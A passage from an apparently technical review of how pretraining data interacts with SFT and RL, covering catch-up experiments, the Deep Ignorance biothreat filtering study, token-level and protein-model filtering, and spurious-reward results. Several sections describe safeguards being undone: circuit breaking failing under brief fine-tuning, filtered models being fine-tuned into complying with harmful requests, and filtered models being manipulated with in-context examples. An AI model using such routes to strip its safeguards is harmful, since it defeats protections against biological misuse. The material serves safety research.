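The gap grows by less than 3 points over all of post-training. When the reference is no SFT, the interaction between pretraining and SFT is 1.2 points, much smaller than when the reference was mixed-quality SFT.

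That average is small because large interactions in opposite directions offset each other. On GSM8K, SFT narrows the gap from 25 points to 12, partly because the combined model is approaching 100%. On MMLU, SFT widens the gap from 4 points to 21, because it raises the combined model's score but lowers the baseline's from 61.7% to 52.1%. After training on very long solutions, the baseline may have lost the ability to turn its general knowledge into a usable answer, though it presumably did not forget the knowledge itself.

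Across all eight tests that the researchers ran both before and after RL, the average gap between the combined model and the baseline instead narrows from 20.8 points to 18.7. RL raised the baseline's average by 1.8 points and lowered the combined model's by 0.3, so it contributed very little to either.

Much of the baseline's gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option graduate science questions, where its score rose from 15.9% to 28.2%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the initial score probably reflects answers that were missing or in the wrong format. RL may have fixed those problems without teaching the model any science.

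The pretraining advantage clearly lasts through this post-training recipe. Whether it grows depends on which tests go into the average.

### Can a model catch up later?

Akter and colleagues tested their "catch-up hypothesis" by giving the baseline twice as much SFT. Its score reached 34.0%, which they report as a gain of 7.4 points over 26.6%. But 26.6% appears to be an average over all three SFT sets, while the models they compare the doubled run with all received curated SFT. The doubled run's weak instruction-following score also resembles those of models given curated SFT. If the doubled run did use the curated set, the right comparison is 29.9%, and doubling SFT added 4.1 points.

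After doubling SFT, the baseline still finished 3.3 points behind the weakest reasoning-pretrained model and 16.9 behind the strongest. But the doubling closed more than half of the original 7.4-point gap with the weakest, which is hard to describe as a failure to catch up. One more doubling with the same benefit would have closed the rest.

The baseline also got less reasoning data than the other models. Doubling SFT added about 50 billion tokens (4.8 million curated samples at about 10,000 tokens each), while the other models had already received 200 billion in pretraining. The extra SFT was probably less varied too, because drawing 4.8 million samples from 1.2 million examples already means about four passes.

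In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied when mathematical reasoning data was introduced to a model with 150 million parameters, while keeping the total amount of that data the same. Every run had 10,000 steps. They measured the average loss on the tokens of correct GSM8K solutions, where lower is better. The loss was 1.74 when reasoning data was present from the start, 1.77 when it began at step 4,000 and 2.41 when it began at step 8,000.

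Introducing the reasoning data earlier was better, but delaying it by 40% of the run did very little harm. In the run with the longest delay, the last 2,000 steps contained only reasoning data, so the high loss may come from the lack of general text as well as the delay. Huang and colleagues did no SFT or RL afterwards, so they could not test whether the differences would last.

They also point out that Akter and colleagues tried only one share of reasoning data, 20%. In their own small model, the loss was lowest at 20%, returned to its original level at 50%, and was far worse at 100%. Adding reasoning data can evidently help or hurt, depending on the amount. Their reasoning dataset was small, so the larger shares repeated it many times, and the best share would probably differ for a larger dataset.

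### Post-training at successive points in pretraining

A researcher can vary how much pretraining data the model sees before post-training begins, rather than what the data contains. This takes much less compute, because one run supplies many base models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained separate copies of each checkpoint with RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. Together with the untreated checkpoint, these give all four combinations of SFT and RL at each length of pretraining.

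RL worked surprisingly early. Applied to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, it raised the share of GSM8K problems solved in one attempt from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did better than SFT alone and about as well as the two together.

With RL in place, removing SFT barely changed the GSM8K score. SFT did help when there was no RL, so the two stages largely duplicated each other on this benchmark. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL alone scored lower than SFT followed by RL at every checkpoint.

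The 18% figure needs a large caveat because, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL improved the model with some random seeds and failed with others. According to the companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four seeds on these early checkpoints and reported the best. If half of all seeds failed, the best of four would still succeed about 94% of the time, but the average gain would be roughly half the reported one. Choosing the best seed only for early checkpoints also makes RL's effect look less dependent on the length of pretraining than it is.

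The reward during training did not reveal failure. At 4 billion tokens, a good and a bad seed had almost identical training curves, but on separate problems the bad seed reached a reward of only 10%, all of it from formatting.

The early checkpoints also differ from models that a developer would build with less data. Developers lower the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end of a planned run, but Bansal and colleagues took their checkpoints partway through a run planned for 50 billion tokens, so the learning rate was still near its peak at 4 billion. A model from a run planned to end at 4 billion tokens might respond to RL differently.

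### More data or a larger model

Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve RL on MATH. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the original data, and a 1-billion-parameter model on the original data plus 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the original model. RL improved the model trained on the extra data substantially more, and for that model RL alone matched SFT.

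The effects of model size and RL were roughly additive, while mathematical pretraining data and RL interacted positively. The extra data was unusually relevant to the test because it included written solutions to MATH-style problems. It also lengthened pretraining by a fifth, and the researchers did not train a model on 10 billion more tokens of general text for comparison.

Bansal and colleagues' results also bear on whether RL merely makes existing solutions more likely. In the example they plot, RL raised pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a checkpoint. When SFT came first, it greatly raised pass@32 from the same checkpoint, and RL then lowered it slightly. They suspect that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, which left RL little to discover.

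That might explain some of the disagreement in earlier studies, but a gain at 32 attempts does not rule out the losses that Yue and colleagues found with more attempts.

### A formula for pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how RL's effect changes with pretraining in models that play chess. They pretrained on records of human games, applied SFT on generated reasoning traces and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Their main comparison covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For pass@1 on puzzles of moderate difficulty, they fitted the formula

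R = f(L) + g(N,T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where R is the score, L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed amount of RL compute used as a reference point. The function g gives the points gained each time RL compute increases tenfold.

Longer pretraining was associated with a larger g (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of T). If g is 4 points after short pretraining and 7 after long pretraining, the formula implies that a hundredfold increase in RL compute adds 8 points in the first case and 14 in the second. The interaction is the difference of 6 points, and it grows with the amount of RL.

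Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. They lowered the learning rate separately for each of 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, which makes these checkpoints closer to finished base models than those of Bansal and colleagues. The pattern did not hold on easy chess puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve. With 16 attempts per puzzle, RL added much less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

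### Does pretraining set the ceiling?

Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining choices determine the final performance ceiling. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues the strongest form of this claim, that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining did not provide. A ceiling is the score a model approaches as a later stage continues indefinitely. To show that pretraining sets the ceiling, researchers would have to run later stages until scores level off and find that no reasonable change to those stages raises or lowers it.

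The 8-billion-parameter experiment used two amounts of SFT for the baseline and a single pass of RL, with no evidence that more training would have stopped helping. Its SFT data also mattered almost as much as its pretraining data. In mathematics and science, the baseline with curated SFT beat the average of the reasoning-pretrained models with mixed-quality SFT.

Bansal and colleagues trained until performance levelled off. On MATH, the same checkpoint reached a higher level with SFT and RL than with RL alone, so the limit depended partly on post-training. Final scores were similar with 5 and 64 attempts per problem during RL, which suggests that too few attempts were not the main constraint. Adding mathematical data to pretraining also raised the level that RL reached.

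*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a similar result for models that act in simulated environments. After RL, models that had first learned from the consequences of their own actions scored higher than models that had only imitated demonstrations. The gap narrowed during RL in some tasks and grew in others, but it never reversed. The models differed in their training before RL, so changing that training can also raise the final score. However, every model received the same number of RL steps, so the final scores are not necessarily the highest the models could reach with more RL.

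The chess formula cannot settle the question because it has no upper limit. R keeps rising as C grows, which can only be true over a limited range. Shen and colleagues used it because most of their RL runs stopped long before the scores levelled off. They could reliably fit an S-shaped curve, which does have an upper limit, only for their 20-million-parameter model. For that model, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher limit, which is direct but narrow support for the claim.

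They also found that, on hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised correct moves into the model's top three choices from a probability below 5% after SFT. A sceptic could still call this amplification, since the moves were unlikely before RL but not impossible.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports a weaker claim about how much training is needed. It reports that full fine-tuning fails to add missing basic skills unless it lasts about as long as pretraining, at which point it amounts to continued pretraining. If so, a later stage can supply what an earlier one left out, but a normal post-training budget may be far too small. A developer who relies on a filtered base model therefore needs to know how much further training would restore the missing capability, and who could afford it.

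## Identical later training on filtered and unfiltered base models

A developer can separate the knowledge in a hazardous capability from the reasoning by training two base models, one on the full corpus and one on the same corpus with the hazardous topic filtered out, and then applying the same later training to both. The models have the same architecture, token count and settings, so the filter is the only planned difference. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built base models like these in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether filtering keeps knowledge about biological threats out of a model.

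### What the filters removed

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. Mid-training added another 50 billion tokens, half of them from instruction data, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers. The simpler filter removes every document that contains at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 technical terms. A finer version passes those documents to a small classifier and removes only the ones the classifier flags.

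The *strong filter* uses only the list in both stages. It removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. The *weak filter* is the same in pretraining but adds the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

The main test is WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Many of the questions can be answered without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

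| Score, % | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | – |

Filtering lowered the biology scores by 8 to 12 points and barely changed the average on general tests. The researchers also trained models with two other combinations of filters. Averaged over the two question formats, all four filtered models scored between 29.9% and 31.0%, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered one. These four scores are so close that chance variation between runs is unlikely to have caused the drop, though there was only one unfiltered model for comparison.

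The list of terms also removed a lot of harmless text. A much more lenient filter, which removed only documents the classifier rated more likely than not to be on the topic, took out 0.9% of the pretraining documents. If that is roughly the share of documents on the topic, about nine in ten of the documents removed by the list were about something else. Losing them probably doesn't explain the lower scores, because the model whose data was filtered with the classifier in both stages kept more of this text and still scored 30.5%.

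Some documents on the topic also got through the filter. The list caught 98% of such documents in a labelled test set. If 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents were on the topic and the list missed 2% of those, about 80,000 would remain. Reasoning training might be able to build on that remainder, as RL did in the arithmetic models when school problems made up only 1% of their earlier training data.

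Training for the filtered models repeated some of the remaining documents to reach the same token count, and the weak filter replaced the documents it removed with ones the classifier had cleared. The measured effect is therefore relative to the replacement text, as in the 8-billion-parameter study.

### A later stage that did not interact with the filter

O'Brien and colleagues wondered whether filtering had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, they gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one the same further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after running the list of terms over that data too. This fills all four cells of the crossed design:

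| Multiple-choice score, % | Before format training | After format training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered base | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| Unfiltered base | 43.6 | 45.6 |

The topic documents have a removal effect of 9.8 points and an addition effect of 9.7, so the interaction is only 0.1 points. Unlike in the invented hazard table, the team could divide the credit without an argument. But with 868 questions, the standard error of the interaction is about 3 points if the errors in the four scores are independent. Other tables in the paper also report scores of 43.0% and 43.2% for what appears to be the same unfiltered model, so testing a model again can change its score by more than 0.1 points.

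Format training is also a poor substitute for reasoning training, because a model that has learned how to answer multiple-choice questions still has to recall the same single fact for each one. None of the *Deep Ignorance* models had reasoning training or a separate instruction-tuning stage. The experiment is good evidence of how filtering affects recall, but it can't show how much filtering would reduce a capability that combines recall with long reasoning.

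### Fine-tuning on other text and on the topic

The team also fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia text unrelated to the topic, and the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity when the topic comes up. Circuit breaking also gave the unfiltered model low biology scores, but it quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

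Two models with similarly low scores can therefore respond very differently to the same later training. The unfiltered model still had the knowledge, so later training only had to remove the obstruction, while the filtered model had little knowledge to recover. This supports the elicitation view described earlier, at least for factual recall.

Fine-tuning on the topic raised the filtered models' scores, which O'Brien and colleagues plot over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, says in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered models were still noticeably below the unfiltered model afterwards. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning.

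The 300 million tokens equal about 0.06% of the number used in each model's pretraining and mid-training. The researchers tested only up to that amount, which doesn't establish how much training full recovery would take. O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" and think the main obstacle for most people would be collecting good data on the topic. The effect of filtering therefore depends on later training including little text on the topic.

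### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Knowledge can also come from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but EleutherAI reports that they nearly matched the unfiltered model when given it.

The prompt largely made up for the missing pretraining documents, so the interaction between the two is negative. The result also shows that the filtered models could still understand technical biology and pick out an answer. The filter seems to have removed facts without much damage to the ability to use them, which is necessary for the design to separate knowledge from reasoning.

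In the running case, removing the hazardous documents could have a large effect on a model on its own and a small effect on the same model with a search tool. A team needs to decide which of these two setups it is protecting against. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the passage without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a question with a one-line answer than for a task that requires combining many passages.

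### Filtering one stage and not the other

If the same facts are in both the pretraining and the mid-training data, filtering either stage alone might do very little, as in the earlier example of duplicated documents. *Deep Ignorance* comes close to testing this. It crosses the two versions of the filter over the two stages (average of the two biology scores, in per cent):

| | Classifier in mid-training | List alone in mid-training |
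|---|---|---|
| Classifier in pretraining | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| List alone in pretraining | 30.4 | 29.9 |

The scores differ by about 1 point, which is less than the sampling error. All four models had some filter in both stages, so the table shows only that the choice of filter made little difference. It doesn't show whether a model can learn the topic from mid-training alone, or forget it when mid-training omits it.

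Two more models would answer that question, one with filtered pretraining and unfiltered mid-training and one with the reverse. Neither would require a new pretraining run, because O'Brien and colleagues released the checkpoints from the end of pretraining. Mid-training is a tenth as long as pretraining, so completing the crossed design this way would take unusually little compute.

### Filtering words instead of documents

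Removing whole documents is imprecise because some documents cover both the targeted topic and other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving related knowledge such as biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

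For the same increase in loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did. For the largest model, the researchers report a 7,000-fold slowdown with the placeholder, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss on medical text with 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering.

The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. Their largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest. If the training data grew in proportion, as is usual for efficient use of compute, the largest model took about 900 times as much compute to train as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in that range. The finding that filtering had more effect on larger models doesn't depend on the exact number.

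Rathi and Radford gave their filtered and unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter models the same instruction tuning before testing them. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's, by the researchers' measure, and a quarter as coherent and relevant.

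The loss of coherence and relevance suggests that token filtering removed more than medical facts. A model that has rarely trained on medical words may not understand the question, and better reasoning would not help it much. Researchers who want to use filtering to vary only a model's knowledge should therefore check that the filtered model can use the facts when the prompt supplies them, as the *Deep Ignorance* models could.

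These tests cover only the two cells after instruction tuning, so they measure the effect of removing the medical text but not its interaction with instruction tuning. Smaller models were not useful here because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for filtering to make a visible difference.

The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of behaviour it targets. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained and instruction-tuned, one of them with toxic and harmful text filtered out of its pretraining data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can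 show without specialist knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that medical filtering made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions.

### The cost of recovery at different model sizes

In *Deep Ignorance*, the fine-tuning ended before the filtered models had caught up. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, continued training until theirs did. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins, and then measured how much further training the filtered models needed to match the unfiltered models' loss on viral sequences. The table shows results for their widest filter, which removed viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of all the sequences. One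 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Compute to recover, exaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | under 0.04 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 14–24 |

Filtering damaged larger models more, and they took more compute to recover. Recovery at 3 billion parameters still took less than half a per cent of pretraining compute, or under $80 at current prices. Restoring missing knowledge of one group of proteins evidently takes far less compute than restoring missing basic skills, which *Physics of Language Models* reports requires nearly repeating pretraining.

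The evidence that recovery would take a great deal of compute for very large models, as a safety team might hope, is weaker than it looks from the table. Recovery took 3 to 6 times as much compute for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million-parameter one, but the larger model also uses 4.1 times as much compute per token. It may therefore have needed no more data than the smaller one.

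Maiwald and colleagues also could pretrain each model only once. The gap on viral proteins was still growing when pretraining ended. At 650 million parameters, it rose from 0.06 after a sixth of the run to 0.15 at the end, on a larger set of test sequences. The effect of removing the viral data therefore depends on how long pretraining lasts, and a study that stops pretraining early will probably underestimate it.

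### Floor effects

On a harder task, filtering seemed to have little effect in small models. Maiwald and colleagues asked the models to rank mutations by their effects, then calculated the correlation between each ranking and laboratory measurements. When the filter removed only viral proteins, the correlation for viral proteins changed by less than 0.02 in models with up to 150 million parameters, but fell by 0.07 at 650 million and 0.12 at 3 billion.

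The small unfiltered models may have already scored so close to the lowest possible value that filtering could not noticeably lower their scores, which is called a floor effect. The small filtered models had therefore not necessarily kept any knowledge of viruses.

Floor effects are a particular problem for measuring interactions, because the model with neither stage usually scores close to the floor. They are worse on tasks with several steps. Suppose a model has to get all five steps of a task right. If reasoning training raises a filtered model's accuracy on each step from 30% to 50%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.2% to 3%, which could easily look like no improvement on a test of 100 tasks. If the same training raises an unfiltered model's accuracy on each step from 60% to 80%, its success rate rises from 8% to 33%. Step accuracy rises by 20 points in both models, but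 only the unfiltered model shows an obvious gain on whole tasks.

The 33% is real, and it is the number that matters to a safety team if only complete successes are dangerous. But reporting only this number would make it seem that reasoning training had no effect on the filtered model. Scoring the individual steps as well would show that the model had improved and might be close to succeeding.

The strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model scored about chance (24.4%) on multiple-choice questions when it rated each answer separately, so a stronger filter could not have lowered that score much further. On ordinary multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above chance, which may reflect a mix of leftover knowledge and skilled guessing.

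One of the team's failed experiments suggests that guessing affects test scores. In mid-training, they gave a filtered model documents with deliberately wrong biology, expecting its scores to fall. Its scores rose on several tests instead. They suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### The same labels for filtered and unfiltered protein models

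Maiwald and colleagues also applied identical supervised fine-tuning to the filtered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models, using laboratory measurements to teach them to rank mutations. One version of the fine-tuning used only non-viral proteins, and the other also included some viral ones. The table gives the average correlation on viral proteins not used in fine-tuning. The researchers report the filtered model's scores and the gaps between the two models, so the unfiltered model's scores can be calculated.

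| Correlation on viral proteins | Before | After non-viral labels | After mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Unfiltered | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

With non-viral labels, the interaction is 0.091 − 0.116, or about −0.03. The fine-tuning helped the filtered model more, so it partly substituted for the missing viral data, probably because some of what makes a mutation harmful is the same in all proteins and the filtered model could learn this from non-viral ones. The gap between the models also narrowed on a second set of viral tests, from 0.154 to 0.123, which makes the direction of the interaction more believable. But the main comparison uses only 18 viral test sets and one pretraining run per model.

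Hazardous capability could behave the same way if general scientific training lets a model work out some of the facts that the filter removed. The interaction between knowledge and later training may therefore not be positive, even if the task seems to need both.

Later training data can hide the effect of filtering by reintroducing the topic. With the mixed labels, only 13 of the 135 training sets were viral, but the gap fell to 0.063 and was no longer statistically significant. A researcher who didn't know about those 13 might have concluded that filtering had made no lasting difference. Any test of a filtered base model should therefore filter the later training data too, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their multiple-choice documents.

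### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave filtered and unfiltered language models the same reasoning training, so none of them measures the interaction at the centre of the running case. Measuring it would require four models: a filtered and an unfiltered base, each with and without reasoning training. The reasoning problems could come from mathematics, code and general science, and researchers would have to check them for the filtered topic. Medicine would be a reasonable stand-in for a dangerous topic and would let researchers publish the tasks and results in full.

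The *Deep Ignorance* models are the obvious base models to start with, but they have two limitations. They process only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the worked answers in the 8-billion-parameter study's curated data averaged more than 10,000. They are also weak for their size. The unfiltered model answers 53% of the full WMDP-Bio set correctly, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. RL might fail on such a base for reasons unrelated to filtering.

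The experiment would need separate scores for recalling facts on the topic, for multi-step tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, and for multi-step tasks where the model has to recall them. The first score shows whether the filter worked, and the second shows whether the reasoning training worked. The third corresponds to the hazardous capability, so it is the score to use for the removal effects and the interaction. WMDP-Bio would be the wrong main test because it mostly measures recall, and O'Brien and colleagues say that it doesn't measure biorisk capability directly.

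The interaction is twice as noisy as a single score, so the experiment would need about four independent runs per cell. Each run has to repeat pretraining, because rerunning only the reasoning stage would miss random variation between base models. One *Deep Ignorance* base model took about five days to train on 128 GPUs, so training four filtered and four unfiltered models would take about 40 days on the same cluster.

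Here are some patterns that the third score might show, with invented numbers (F = filtered base, U = unfiltered base, R = reasoning training):

| F | F + R | U | U + R | Removal effect of documents | Removal effect of reasoning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 10% | 50% | 42 | 40 | Either change alone would prevent most successes |
| 5% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 25 | 20 | The effects add, so each stage has a definite share |
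| 5% | 8% | 45% | 50% | 42 | 5 | The task is mostly recall, and filtering is the useful change |
| 5% | 45% | 10% | 50% | 5 | 40 | Filtering gives little protection once the model can reason |
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 | The tasks are too hard to show anything |

The fourth pattern would worry a developer who relies on filtering, and the recall score would help explain the pattern. If the filtered model's recall rose during reasoning training, then either the training data contained the topic or the training drew out knowledge from documents that the filter had missed. Better filtering might fix either problem. If recall stayed at chance, the model was probably working out what it needed from general science, and the developer could not prevent that by removing more documents on the topic.

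## One reinforcement learning recipe on different existing base models

That experiment would require weeks of pretraining. Researchers can avoid this by downloading base models that other developers have released, applying one RL recipe to each, and comparing the gains. Each base model needs only one RL run and a test before and after it.

Two bases tested this way fill all four cells of a crossed design, so the interaction between the choice of base and RL is easy to calculate. It is much harder to identify which difference between the bases produces that interaction. The filtered and unfiltered bases in *Deep Ignorance* differed in one planned respect, but models from different companies differ in their pretraining data, often in size, and in their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may split a number into single digits, for example, while another splits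 it into groups of digits. Some models have also had mid-training that the developer never described. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that several possible causes change together and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Qwen and Llama on a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of RL. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%, so the interaction between base model and RL is roughly 30 points.

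Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the models' reasoning habits explained the gap. They had another model count how often each base model checked its results, abandoned a failing approach (backtracking), set an intermediate goal, or worked backwards from the target. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before RL began. But the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the researchers then changed the habits directly.

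The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits, a step they call priming, and then applied the same RL. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen, so priming added roughly 30 points or more to its final score. In two control versions, the examples had either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length. Llama again finished at about 30–35%, so extra length alone evidently did not help. Priming only with solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones.

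Every set of reasoning examples included backtracking, and none showed plain step-by-step arithmetic without any of the four habits. These controls therefore do not rule out the possibility that Llama would have benefited from seeing any worked attempts at the game.

A second experiment deals with this better. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four habits, or on the same amount of text with few of them. They had a model rewrite both sets into the same format of question, thinking and answer. After RL, the Llama trained on the habit-rich text performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. The habits were the main planned difference between the two sets, although web pages that contain backtracking may also cover harder problems.

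A thousand examples were enough to fix Llama's problem without new pretraining. The original comparison alone might have suggested that Llama's pretraining caused the problem and that only new pretraining could fix it. Lewontin made a similar point about inherited disorders, that the source of a difference need not be the best thing to change.

### Rewards that carry no information

The reward in the Countdown experiment was accurate for both models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an accurate reward matters by applying RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, and replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before RL.

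| RL rewarded an answer if | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a wrong answer that the base model favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a final answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The researchers repeated this with nine other models. Most of the rewards also helped the other Qwen models, but the wrong-answer and coin-flip rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo, and sometimes lowered their scores.

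RL with coin-flip rewards is a useful reference version. RL with correct rewards adds 29.1 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared with no RL, but 7.7 compared with the same RL using coin-flip rewards. The second figure measures what the model gained from being told which answers were right. A developer who tested a new reward only on this model, and only against the model before RL, could easily mistake a worthless reward for a good one.

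Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Before RL, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After RL with the worthless rewards, over 90% of its answers contained code. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but those were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest.

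To test whether the habit of writing code caused the gain, the researchers forced each model to begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training, and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also changed the rewards so that an answer containing Python earned nothing. The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected, but the reward for wrong answers still helped it as much as before on MATH-500, so writing code explains only part of the gain. The reward for boxed answers had hurt OLMo2-7B-SFT, but it produced a gain of 8.9 points once answers containing Python earned nothing.

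Random rewards should, on average, push a model in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect they do have to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a limit of 20% either way. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, further penalties have no effect, but rewards still raise it. A token that starts at 50% can cross either limit, so the two corrections roughly cancel. A token that starts at 85% cannot cross the upper limit, which would be 102%, so only the upward correction applies and random rewards make tokens that were already likely more likely.

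The experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and results varied widely between seeds. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. If a base model usually prefers its best way of solving a problem, making its answers less varied raises its score. A February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* goes further than the original, stating in its abstract that such gains may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

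### When a base model has seen the test

A base model may be very confident in an answer because it has already seen the question. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these unfinished questions correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any of the problems. The pretraining data for Qwen2.5 therefore very likely contained much of MATH-500, which is known as contamination.

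Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on long arithmetic expressions that a program generated at random, so no model could have memorised them. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on longer expressions, and rewarding the opposite of the right answer made the model's performance collapse. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, is the main reason for Qwen's gains from worthless rewards.

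The arithmetic experiment alone does not establish this, because it changed more than contamination. The expressions test calculation, whereas MATH-500 tests problem-solving, and writing code that never runs helps little with multiplying long decimals. The correct reward also changed. Few attempts matched every decimal place, so it gave partial credit based on how close the answer was.

AIME has new problems each year, which allows a closer comparison using both studies. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the same model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, rewards other than correct ones changed it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The base model, recipe and type of problem were the same for both years,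 so the difference fits contamination well. But Wu and colleagues' test sets have only 30 problems per year, so 10 points is about three problems.

Another part of the apparent gain comes from prompting. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored far better before RL without the chat template, the standard markers that show where a user's turn begins and ends. Much of what RL seemed to add was performance the base model could already reach without the template.

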